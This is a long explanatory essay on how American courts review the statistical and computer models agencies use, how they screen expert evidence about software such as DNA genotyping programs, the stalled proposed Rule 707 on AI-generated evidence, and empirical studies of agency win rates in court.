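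The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's use of a statistical model in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (1998). The EPA wanted to tighten emission limits for coal-fired boilers and needed to know how much a newer type of burner reduced pollution. It collected data on 53 boilers that already had the burners, fitted equations relating each boiler's reduction to its original emissions, and used the equations to predict what other boilers could achieve. The court called statistics a "technical wilderness" that judges should not explore too far, but it still reviewed the analysis step by step.

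The power company complained that the equations left out the age of the equipment, the layout of the furnace and other factors. The D.C. Circuit held that a critic must identify a major missing factor and show that it matters, and the company had offered no data. The company also objected that the EPA had ignored the uncertainty in its predictions, so that only half of the boilers could meet the predicted levels. The judges replied that some points always fall on either side of a fitted line. That is a good defense of the regression, but it does not show where to set a limit that individual boilers must meet. The judges also noted that 32 of the 53 boilers already met the new limits. They noticed that one of the two equations rested on only 14 boilers, a weakness the company had not pressed. Statisticians usually want about 30 data points even for a simple regression.

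### A forecast that looked wrong and then looked better

In a later case with the same name, the D.C. Circuit (2001) reviewed the EPA's forecast of how much fuel power plants would burn in 2007, which the agency had used to set each state's pollution budget. The EPA had applied growth rates that its planning model produced for 2001–2010 to the years 1996–2007. Plants in Michigan and West Virginia were already burning more fuel in 1998 than the EPA had forecast for 2007.

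The D.C. Circuit upheld the planning model itself. Several states thought their own forecasts were better, but the EPA was entitled to prefer one consistent method. However, the agency had never explained why it borrowed its growth rates from a different period or how they could be right when the latest figures contradicted them, so the court told it to supply reasons. The court also rejected a claim by factories that their low smokestacks sent less pollution to other states, because they had not measured the difference.

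The EPA then announced that it would keep its original projections and explained them more fully. It argued that running the model for extra years would have meant simplifying it elsewhere, and that historical data showed fuel use sometimes fell for several years. By 2001, Michigan's plants were burning 8.7 percent less fuel than the EPA had forecast for 2007. The D.C. Circuit accepted the explanation and upheld the forecast in *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). It also found that the EPA had wrongly added new material without inviting comments, but concluded that comments would probably not have changed the rule.

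Asking the EPA to explain its forecast let the judges act on a real warning sign without pretending to know the right answer, even if three years of litigation could be seen as producing only better paperwork. If they had replaced the forecast with one based on the 1998 figures, they might have made it worse, because those figures turned out to be a poor guide to the next few years, at least in Michigan.

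### Did the cases produce a usable standard?

McGarity and Wagner reviewed thirty years of challenges to EPA models and found that judges usually deferred, particularly when both sides had qualified experts. Nearly all the successful challenges involved a plausible, well-documented criticism that the agency had answered vaguely or not at all. Agencies were also vulnerable when they used a model outside what modelers call its "application niche," the conditions it was designed for.

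Cases about a landfill test show how such a requirement can become more precise. The test estimated how much poison would leach out of waste in a badly run municipal landfill. In one case, a court accepted the test in general but would not let the EPA use it for mining waste without some evidence that mining waste could end up in those conditions. The agency later found witnesses who had seen this happen, and the court accepted their evidence, though it was thin. In the same decision, the court refused to let the agency use the test on waste from old gasworks. Nobody had produced that waste for over 40 years, and the EPA could not show that it was going to landfills. An agency lawyer could learn from these rulings that a worst-case assumption needs evidence that the worst case occurs, but not that it is typical.

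The courts were less clear about validation, which means comparing a model's predictions with measurements. They seldom required an agency to do this before using a model. The best-known exception involved two power plants on Lake Erie, where the EPA had allowed a 400 percent increase in emissions based on a model of how air pollution spreads. A federal appeals court held that the agency should have tested the model at that unusual location, but later stressed that it was not demanding validation at every site. Another appeals court had not required the EPA to check its predictions against monitored air.

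Some judges went much further on their own authority. In *Gulf South Insulation*, a court threw out a ban on a type of foam insulation, partly because it considered a single study of 240 rats bad science. McGarity and Wagner regard this and several other rulings as outliers that give agencies little idea how to avoid similar rulings. They also report that judges sometimes punished the EPA for admitting uncertainty, so the agency sometimes hid the weaknesses in its models, and other judges then rejected those models as badly explained.

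As a standard, the rational-relationship test does well on generality, since judges have applied it to air pollution, landfills, boilers and electricity demand. It is also open to revision, as the Michigan forecast shows, and courts have followed it fairly consistently, apart from the outliers. It is weakest on specificity, because no engineer could derive a maximum error rate or a minimum sample size from these cases. But the requirement to use a model only within its application niche is concrete enough to act on. A developer can list a model's assumptions and check whether they hold for the people or things it will be used on, as the EPA could have done for MDI with a chemistry handbook.

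Agencies can also learn from the cases how to document their work. McGarity and Wagner advise an agency to describe its model, state and defend the assumptions, ask for comments on them, and answer the serious comments. Good engineers would do most of this anyway. These steps make errors easier for outsiders to find, though they don't ensure that the model is accurate.

### How strict the test is now

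Recent Supreme Court rulings have kept the *State Farm* test but left its strictness hard to predict. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed limits on media ownership, using poor data on how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. It had asked for better data and received none. The justices unanimously upheld its prediction of that effect and noted that the Administrative Procedure Act imposes no general duty to conduct statistical studies.

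In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), however, the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an agency's plan. The EPA had worked out which measures would cost-effectively reduce pollution drifting across the borders of 23 states. Court orders then removed 12 of those states from the plan, along with more than 70 percent of the emissions it was meant to address. The majority found that the agency had probably failed to explain why the same measures still made sense for the remaining states. The dissenters replied that the critics had barely raised this point with the agency, and that its calculations probably did not depend on the number of states. The ruling was preliminary, but anyone who changes a model's inputs and keeps its outputs faces the same question of whether those outputs still make sense.

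A day later, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, the practice by which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find that it gives the agency discretion. Courts still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices. In the MDI case, the D.C. Circuit had relied on *Chevron* when it accepted that the Clean Air Act allowed a generic model. A court today would decide that point independently, but it would still ask only whether the model's fit to MDI was rational.

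In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court moved back toward deference. A lower court had faulted the environmental study for a planned Utah railway because it did not adequately address the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled for the railway and held that judges should give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of such studies. The case arose under a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to avoid them, so the ruling may have limited influence on how courts review other technical choices.

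### From computer models to machine learning

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, applied the *State Farm* test to systems that learn from data. Agencies often buy these systems much as they buy office equipment, so a vendor may settle policy questions, such as which errors matter most, without any official considering them. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency acts arbitrarily when it leaves such choices to a vendor without deliberating.

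It is harder to say whether a court could tell if the resulting system was rational. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, explores this question with three hypothetical rules. In the simplest, a model detects that companies making a certain kind of short-term loan often break securities law. Officials confirm the pattern in their own records and require more disclosure from those companies. A court could review this rule like any other, because the reasons for it no longer depend on the model.

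In another example, a model predicts that drugs with a particular combination of three features will harm children. Nobody knows why, and no historical data confirm the prediction, but the model has done well in tests, so the Food and Drug Administration requires extra trials for such drugs. The agency could tell a court how it built and tested the model, but not why the prediction is true. *Machine Rulemaking* contrasts this with a conventional model of the beluga whale population in an Alaskan inlet. A judge could understand each of the whale model's variables, such as deaths from killer whales, without following the mathematics. With machine learning, *Machine Rulemaking* warns, judges might have to choose between optimization algorithms.

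This probably exaggerates the difference. The judges in the MDI case needed to know that the model assumed a gas and that MDI was a solid, but they did not need to follow the equations for how gases disperse. A court could similarly ask whether a drug model's training data included children, or drugs of the type in question, without knowing how the software adjusted its internal weights.

The note makes a stronger point about an agency's duty to consider the factors a statute requires. An agency might train a model on data about all three required factors, but the model's output might depend almost entirely on two of them. Engineers can detect some failures of this kind by changing one input at a time and checking whether the output changes, but this test would not fully explain a complex model.

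In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Arvind Salem is particularly concerned about commercial models. Licensing terms often prevent an agency from seeing the vendor's training data, which may include racist posts from social media. He argues that an agency using such a model would in some respect be taking race into account, which the law forbids. But prejudiced text in the training data may not have affected a particular decision, so a court would need evidence from the model's outputs, such as different treatment of applications that are identical except for the applicant's race.

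Salem and *Machine Rulemaking* both consider the reply that human officials are also black boxes. Courts cannot read an official's mind, so they check the official's stated reasons and procedures. But officials know they may have to justify a decision, and a sensible one would notice if every claim marked for delay came from a person named Daniel. A model would not detect that pattern unless someone had built a check for it.

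The note also questions whether *Baltimore Gas* should protect every agency that uses advanced software. The Court deferred so heavily to the nuclear regulator because the agency was answering a very uncertain question in its own field. An agency expert in drugs may know little about machine learning, and extracting dates from medical records with a model is a task with definite answers. On this view, a court should base its deference on the question the agency faced and the agency's experience with such questions, however complex the software.

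### Testing a model on cases decided by hand

Courts usually judge a rule by what the agency knew when it adopted it. But a model can pass its initial tests and fail later because the people it assesses have changed or someone has retrained it. *Machine Rulemaking* therefore proposes annual reports on error rates and a right to challenge an agency's decision to keep using a model. Anyone can already petition an agency to repeal a rule, but courts defer heavily to the agency if it refuses.

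Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose producing the missing evidence through what they call prospective benchmarking. When an agency starts using an AI tool, it would set aside a random sample of new cases for staff to decide without the tool, and then compare the results. Random selection is essential. When the Social Security Administration compared offices that volunteered to use one of its tools with offices that refused, the volunteers may have done better because they had more committed managers.

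Suppose an agency uses a model to approve or deny benefit claims. It picks 400 new claims at random and has experienced staff decide them without seeing the model's output. (These figures are invented; Engstrom and Ho do not specify a sample size.) The staff's decisions differ from the model's on 40 claims, or 10 percent. The standard error, which measures how much this percentage would typically vary between samples, is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 7 to 13 percent. If the model handles 50,000 such claims a year, staff would probably have decided between 3,500 and 6,500 of them differently.

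A court could compare this result with the agency's prediction of how often the model would agree with its staff. The benchmark would support a prediction of about 90 percent agreement but contradict one of 98 percent, since a 2 percent rate of disagreement is far outside the interval. If the agency had justified the model with the 98 percent prediction and kept relying on it without explanation, that would look like the third failing on the *State Farm* list.

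The court could not conclude that the model was wrong in 10 percent of cases, because the staff might have made some of the mistakes. A second group of staff could decide the same 400 claims independently. If the two groups disagreed on 12 percent of them, the model's 10 percent disagreement with staff would look much less alarming. It would also matter whether most of the 40 disagreements were claims that the model denied and staff would have approved.

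An acceptable average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose 20 of the 400 claimants have cerebral palsy, and the model disagrees with staff on six of them. That is 30 percent, but the sample is so small that the confidence interval runs from about 15 to 52 percent. The result would justify an order to explain the difference or collect a larger sample, but would only weakly support any exact estimate of the problem.

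Engstrom and Ho recognize that the comparison can mislead. Staff who have worked with a tool for years may start to look only for the errors it flags, so Engstrom and Ho recommend including people who learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff who fear for their jobs may take unusual care in order to make the tool look bad, while those who like it may try to match its answers. Having teams review the cases would make it harder for either group to skew the results. The agency also loses the tool's benefits for the cases in the sample, but this loss is modest unless the tool is already well proven.

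Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress, the president or the agencies could introduce benchmarking, or that courts could treat using an AI tool without benchmarking as arbitrary. The judicial route is the least certain, because *Vermont Yankee* prevents judges from inventing procedures and *Prometheus* rejected a general duty to carry out studies. A challenger would do better to rely on the MDI case, in which the EPA dropped its reality check without replacing it and applied the model inflexibly despite specific evidence that it did not fit. If claimants showed that a benefits model fails for people with a particular diagnosis, a judge could require the agency to answer with evidence, and a benchmark might be the easiest evidence to produce.

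## How courts screen expert evidence about software and AI

A company sued over an AI product often has no record of its reasons like the one a government agency would keep, so judges and jurors learn about the technology mainly from witnesses the two sides pay. The rules on expert evidence therefore determine which technical criticisms a jury hears.

### From general acceptance to reliability

The oldest American test for scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). A man on trial for murder wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie-detector test, which measured blood pressure. The appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of the testimony, holding that a scientific technique must first gain general acceptance in its field. A judge applying *Frye* only has to find out whether specialists accept the technique. But the test keeps out sound new methods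 and lets in poor ones that their field accepts.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The published studies of human patients had found no link, so the families' experts relied on animal studies and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts rejected this evidence under *Frye*. The justices held that Rule 702 had superseded *Frye* and that judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's method is scientifically valid and fits the facts. They suggested five factors, none decisive. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, feared that judges would have to become amateur scientists.

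*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned an electrician with lung cancer who blamed chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with huge doses of those chemicals. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and that appeals courts should overturn such decisions only for abuse of discretion. That standard also limited what the Arkansas appeal settled, and it slows the growth of case law on scientific methods.

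In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court applied the *Daubert* test to engineers. The case arose after a minivan's tire blew out and a passenger died. The family's expert examined the worn tire by sight and touch, found too few signs of misuse, and concluded that it must have been defective. The justices upheld the exclusion of his opinion because nothing showed that other tire experts drew conclusions this way. They added that a judge may choose which *Daubert* factors suit the field, and that experts must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work.

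Rulemakers wrote this approach into Rule 702 in 2000, but many judges applied it loosely. Participants at a conference on the problem discussed rulings that treated weaknesses in an expert's opinion as affecting only how much weight it deserved, and sent every challenge to the jury (*Conference on Proposed Amendments*, 2019). Rulemakers responded in 2023 by amending the rule to state the burden of proof (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The amendment makes clear that the judge must decide whether the expert meets each requirement.

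### The factors applied to a safety test

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Before release, its developer had asked the model 500 separate questions about drug doses and received no dangerous answers. The user's expert says this test was inadequate because the model makes more mistakes late in long conversations. (The case and its figures are invented.) A judge could apply the *Daubert* factors as follows:

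- Can anyone test the expert's claim, and has she done so? She could ask the same 500 questions at the end of long conversations. If ten answers are dangerous, she has evidence. If she says only that the test looked too short to her, the judge has nothing to check. She would also need the version of the model that the user had, which the developer may have withdrawn.
- Have other researchers reviewed the method? Published work on long conversations would help her, even if it covered older models, because the judge is assessing how she tested and not what she found.
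- What is the error rate? Suppose she used a second AI model to label the answers safe or dangerous, and doctors find that it mislabels 3 percent of them. That could mean 15 wrong labels in 500, so all ten dangerous answers might be labeling mistakes. Doctors would have to read those ten.
- Did written standards control the work? A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The expert should have decided before she began how long the conversations would be, how often to repeat each question and what would count as dangerous.
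- Do specialists generally accept the method? Under *Frye* this would settle the matter. Under *Daubert* a new method can still come in if it does well on the other factors.

Under *Joiner*, a court can also exclude an expert's opinion if the results behind it are not closely enough connected to the injury. If the user's conversation was only three messages long, the expert's results may be correct but irrelevant to the injury.

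She might also argue that 500 questions are too few. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 independent questions is (1 − p)^500. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.6 percent, so a test with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 0.6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 such questions a month would produce about 600 dangerous answers. The calculation is standard statistics and should easily satisfy Rule 702. But it does not establish that the developer should have asked 5,000 questions, which depends on what the extra testing would have cost and what harm it would have prevented.

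### Software that interprets mixed DNA

No court has yet issued a long series of rulings on AI safety tests. The best historical comparison is probabilistic genotyping, the use of software to interpret DNA samples that contain material from several people. A tiny sample may have lost some of a person's genetic markers or picked up stray ones, and copying the DNA in the laboratory adds false signals, so analysts often cannot separate the contributors by eye.

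The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the estimated probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the estimated probability of the same data if an unknown person contributed instead. If the two probabilities are one in 20 and one in 20 million, the ratio is one million. Nobody can look up the correct ratio for a real sample, because it depends on the program's assumptions about lost and stray markers. Researchers therefore validate a program on mixtures they have made themselves, checking that it gives high ratios to people whose DNA is in the mixture and low ratios to people whose DNA is not.

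TrueAllele, a commercial DNA-analysis program from Pittsburgh, reached an appeals court first. *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012) concerned a Pennsylvania state trooper accused of murdering a dentist. Three experts gave the jury statistics of 13,000, 23 million and, using TrueAllele, 189 billion for the same DNA from under the victim's fingernails. The appeals court upheld the use of TrueAllele, reasoning that scientists can validate a program without seeing its source code, the instructions that programmers write. In 2015, a California appeals court refused to make the company disclose the code.

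New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) exposed a weakness in that reasoning. The city's laboratory used FST in about 1,350 cases from 2011 until early 2017. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the source code to the defense in a gun case. The defense expert found a function that dropped some genetic data from the calculation. The laboratory had added this function after FST's original validation and had not publicly disclosed it. The laboratory said the function's effect on results was insignificant. Even so, a validation study covers only the version tested, and defendants had no way of learning that the program had changed.

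STRmix, a program from New Zealand and Australia, also had coding errors. One led authorities in Queensland to correct the statistics in 60 criminal cases in 2015. A year later, in the New York murder case *People v. Hillary*, TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, while STRmix linked the defendant to the sample. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program on its own equipment, and he later acquitted the defendant.

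*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) is the leading federal ruling. Police in Michigan found a pistol with DNA from three people on it. STRmix, a DNA-analysis program, calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million for a man whose share of the DNA would have been about 7 percent. A presidential advisory council had concluded in 2016 that studies supported such programs for three-person mixtures only if the person in question had contributed at least 20 percent of the DNA. STRmix's developers and 31 laboratories responded with pooled results from more than 2,800 mixtures.

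The trial judge excluded the evidence. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed her after applying the *Daubert* factors. Researchers had tested STRmix and published dozens of articles on it, and many laboratories used it, including the FBI's. In one study, the program correctly excluded 99.1 percent of people whose DNA was known not to be in a mixture. The court regarded most of the remaining criticisms as matters for the jury. Since the 2023 amendment, a judge would have to examine more closely whether the laboratory had applied the program reliably to so small a share of DNA.

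A month earlier, a New Jersey appeals court in *State v. Pickett* gave the defense access to TrueAllele's source code before any ruling on the program's reliability. The company had objected that reading the program's 170,000 or so lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court pointed to errors that outsiders had found in FST and STRmix, and noted that a confidentiality order could protect the company's secrets. It told judges to consider whether an expert has given a rational basis for needing the code, how specific the request is, and how well the court can protect the code.

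### What the DNA rulings settled

By the time *Gissantaner* was decided in 2021, 12 years after the *Foley* trial, courts broadly agreed that prosecutors could use a genotyping program if published studies supported it and the laboratory had validated it on its own equipment. Laboratories can act on that requirement, but its specific content came largely from scientists. In 2015 a working group of forensic laboratories published guidelines on validating these programs, including advice on how many contributors and how little DNA the tests should cover. Judges could then assess a laboratory against those guidelines.

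The courts did not settle who may see the source code. New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), although the defense had not seen the code and the developer had helped write many of the validation studies. A New Jersey defendant with the same objection could rely on *Pickett*. The courts also disagreed about FST. In March 2020, New York's highest court held that trial judges should not have admitted FST results without a hearing on whether scientists accepted the program. A few months later, a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit them. By then, the laboratory had not used FST in new cases for three years.

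Courts had better conditions for screening evidence from these programs than they will have for most AI products. Only a few programs mattered, they all did the same job, and prosecutors kept bringing their results to court for over a decade. Scientists could also make test samples with known answers. A chatbot developer, by contrast, may replace its model several times in a year, and experts may disagree about what a correct answer would have been.

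### Machine output without an expert

Genotyping results normally reach a jury through an analyst whom the defense can question. Federal rulemakers became concerned about output presented without such an analyst. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition search but does not know how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the witness offers no expert opinion. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

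Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have had to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness, according to the summary of the published text in Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* notes that the rule exempted simple scientific instruments. The evidence committee approved the draft for comment in May 2025, and the Standing Committee, which supervises all the federal rules committees, agreed in June. It was published in August, with comments due by February 16, 2026, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025).

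Commenters disagreed about whether proposed Rule 707 was needed. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) includes testimony that parties were unlikely to offer AI conclusions without an expert because doing so would be risky for them. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule, to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

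Others supported the aim but thought the text would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favors free markets, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Listing conditions for using AI without an expert can seem to encourage parties to do without one. Most commenters also found "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert vouching for it.

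The committee rewrote the draft in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" only, requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note that accompanies the rule would have judges consider the following:

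- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access, for example through research licenses
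- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the system works

This list is more specific than anything in *Daubert*, and much of it addresses what lawyers fought over in the DNA cases. The second item is the question about the 7 percent contributor in *Gissantaner*. Research licenses might spare courts some disputes like *Pickett*, though an evaluator with a license to run a program would not necessarily see a function like the one hidden in FST. The note also says that a judge should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable, but that an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained it and producing studies that show a low error rate.

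### How the proposal stalled

After three years of studying the subject, the evidence committee decided on May 7, 2026, not to advance the revised rule or publish it for another round of comments. It wanted technology specialists to examine the draft first and help it decide whether any rule was necessary. The Standing Committee received the proposal for its June 3–4 meeting for information only, and the draft stayed with the evidence committee for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was now more than three years from taking effect.

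The specialists met the committee in Boston on October 15. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI. They raise a question of authenticity (whether an item is what its owner says it is), and the committee has a separate draft rule for them, Rule 901(c). Under that draft, a party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine.

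The committee has kept that draft in reserve, in case it is needed quickly, because it has seen few such disputes. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey by the courts' research agency, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Those figures make caution reasonable, though they cannot include fakes that nobody noticed. Rulemakers who wait for cases also lose the main advantage of writing a rule in advance.

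Rule 707 has stalled. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and about how to define AI. Bellin goes further and writes that the federal proposal did not survive public comment, while American states have not agreed on a solution either. In Canada, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting its own rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have a text in November 2026. For now, American judges must apply the existing rules case by case when AI output is offered without an expert.

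### Reliable evidence and reasonable design

Rule 707 concerns whether a jury may rely on a system's output as proof of some fact. Even a perfect version of the rule would not settle whether a developer had designed its product with reasonable care. To decide that, a court must ask whether the developer should have built the system differently, given what the alternatives would have cost and what harm they would have prevented.

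A system's output can be unreliable as evidence even if its design is reasonable. Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 10,000 patients for a cancer that 100 of them have. The model flags 95 of the 100, along with 10 percent of the 9,900 healthy patients, or 990 people. Only 95 of the 1,085 flagged patients have cancer, about 9 percent, so a flag is poor evidence that a particular person was ill. But if a cheap and safe second test follows, the design may be reasonable, because it misses only five cases. Conversely, a reliable record can come from a badly designed system. A self-driving car's log may show that the car detected a pedestrian two seconds before hitting her and did not brake, and that log may be the best proof that the braking system was badly designed.

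Rulings on experts also leave the design question undecided. The judge in the painkiller case might admit both the user's expert and a company expert who considers single questions an adequate test. A later court could cite that decision on which methods experts may use, but not on how the company should have tested its chatbot. If the judge excluded the user's expert and the claim failed, the company would win without a judge or jury finding that its test was adequate.

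The considerations in the draft note could still influence design where a developer wants courts to accept its software's output. A company that sells forensic software has good reason to keep audit records and license its program to independent researchers, because a judge might otherwise exclude the results, and customers would then stop buying. The maker of a general chatbot would lose little if courts refused to accept its answers as evidence.

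## What counts of court decisions show

Lawyers remember cases such as *State Farm* and *Gissantaner* partly because they are unusual. Researchers have counted hundreds or thousands of rulings on agencies and expert witnesses to find out how ordinary cases end. Hardly any of these rulings involve AI, and many do not depend on a technical question. The counts are therefore better evidence of how judges behave than of how well they understand AI models.

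### How often agencies win

Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, searched a legal database for Supreme Court decisions containing the phrase "arbitrary and capricious," from the term of *State Farm* to 2014. Removing criminal and purely constitutional cases, and *State Farm* itself, left 64 decisions. Agencies lost five because the justices found their action arbitrary, and three more partly for that reason and partly because the agencies had misread a statute. Agencies won 87 or 92 percent of the time, depending on whether those three count as losses. Gersen and Vermeule conclude that the deferential *Baltimore Gas* describes the Court's practice better than *State Farm* does.

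Some of their coding favors agencies. They list *Heckler v. Chaney* as a finding that an agency did not act arbitrarily, but the justices held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. They also count a labor case as a win because the agency's rule was acceptable, even though the agency had applied it wrongly. Agencies still win 86 percent of the cases if *Heckler* is dropped and the labor case and the three mixed cases are counted as losses. A more serious limitation is that few of the 64 cases concerned technical predictions. Fourteen involved the health department, often over benefits or payments to hospitals, and only six involved the EPA.

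The count also ends before some notable government defeats. The Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court After FCC v. Prometheus* describes two from the first Trump administration, which tried to add a citizenship question to the census and to end protection from deportation for immigrants who arrived as children. The Supreme Court then ruled unanimously for the government in *Prometheus*.

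Agencies win less often in the appeals courts, which hear far more of these cases. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) covers 653 published rulings from 1996 to 2006 on decisions by the EPA or the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. The agencies won 64 percent. But Gersen and Vermeule point out that 554 of the rulings concerned the labor board. The EPA won nearly 80 percent of its cases.

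Miles and Sunstein chose these agencies because their decisions are easy to classify as liberal or conservative. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were much more likely to find a conservative decision arbitrary than a liberal one, and Republican appointees showed the opposite pattern. Both tendencies were stronger when all the judges on a panel had been appointed by presidents of the same party. An engineer cannot rely on a requirement if its meaning depends on which judges hear the case. But labor disputes are unusually partisan, and judges may not divide the same way over whether a test set was large enough.

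The Environmental Law Institute's *EPA On Appeal* summarizes a study that deals more directly with technical decisions. Christopher Schroeder and Robert Glicksman analyzed all of the more than 300 appeals court decisions from the 1990s in which the EPA was a named party. Judges were reluctant to overrule the agency on questions of degree and declined to second-guess whether its data were adequate. This fits McGarity and Wagner's reading of the modeling cases and helps explain why courts never set a minimum sample size in those cases.

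It is less clear whether the official standard of review affects who wins. According to Gersen and Vermeule, David Zaring combined earlier studies with new data and found that agencies won about 70 percent of their cases under every standard he examined. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) used language models to classify about 500,000 published cases starting in 1875 and found no consistent link between the deference rules of the time and agencies' success. By contrast, *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's study of 1,330 appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013, found that deference seemed to matter in those courts.

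Early figures since *Loper Bright* are consistent with Barnett and Walker's. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors regulation, found that agencies' success rate fell from roughly 70 percent under *Chevron* to 57 percent in the fourteen months after *Loper Bright*, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). The foundation, which welcomes the end of *Chevron*, treats the fall as a sign that the ruling is working. Fourteen months is a short period, and *Loper Bright* changed how courts read statutes, so the fall is weak evidence of how they review a technical model.

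### Why a high win rate does not prove that review is weak

Win rates are hard to interpret because agencies adapt to the courts. In a hypothetical example, strict judges strike down any rule based on an unvalidated model. Agencies respond by validating 90 of their next 100 models, so they lose ten cases. Now suppose the judges are lenient and object only to obvious blunders. Agencies stop validating, and ten of their next 100 rules contain an obvious blunder. Agencies win 90 percent of their cases either way, but validation becomes normal practice only under the strict judges.

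Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge this problem and add that the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in the Supreme Court, often decides whether an agency may ask the justices to hear its case, and may choose only strong ones. But they think such selection probably has little effect, partly because Zaring found similar win rates under different standards. His result could equally support the opposite conclusion, because Priest and Klein's theory of settlement also predicts similar win rates.

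Agencies do not always adapt. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) counted challenges to the first Trump administration's regulatory policies and found that the administration won far less often than earlier ones. The legal test had hardly changed. The difference may have come from weaker explanations by agencies, less sympathetic judges or both, and a win rate does not show which.

### What happens after an agency loses

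An agency that loses in court can often make the same decision again with better reasons. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) examined the common assumption that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. In *Ossification Revisited*, Jordan (2000) asked whether such rulings stopped agencies from carrying out their policies. Walker (2021) used freedom of information requests to follow immigration cases in *Remand and Dialogue*. For *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review*, Bondy, Platt and Sunkin (2015) surveyed the lawyers of people who had sued public bodies in England and Wales.

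| Study | Cases followed | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Schuck and Elliott | Federal agency decisions that appeals courts sent back in the mid-1980s | Challengers obtained major changes in about 40 percent |
| Jordan | About 60 rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back, 1985–1995 | Agencies carried out their policies in about 80 percent |
| Walker | 213 immigration cases that appeals courts sent back | Immigrants obtained at least some of the relief they wanted in 51 percent and lost in 21 percent; the rest were unclear or unfinished |
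| Bondy and colleagues | 95 successful claims decided between July 2010 and February 2012 | Claimants gained a tangible benefit in 79 percent |

Schuck and Elliott's 40 percent and Jordan's 80 percent are compatible. Jordan looked only at rules, while Schuck and Elliott's cases included many decisions about individual people and companies. An agency can also make a major concession and still keep its main policy. By Jordan's measure, the EPA's fuel forecast for Michigan would count as a success for the agency.

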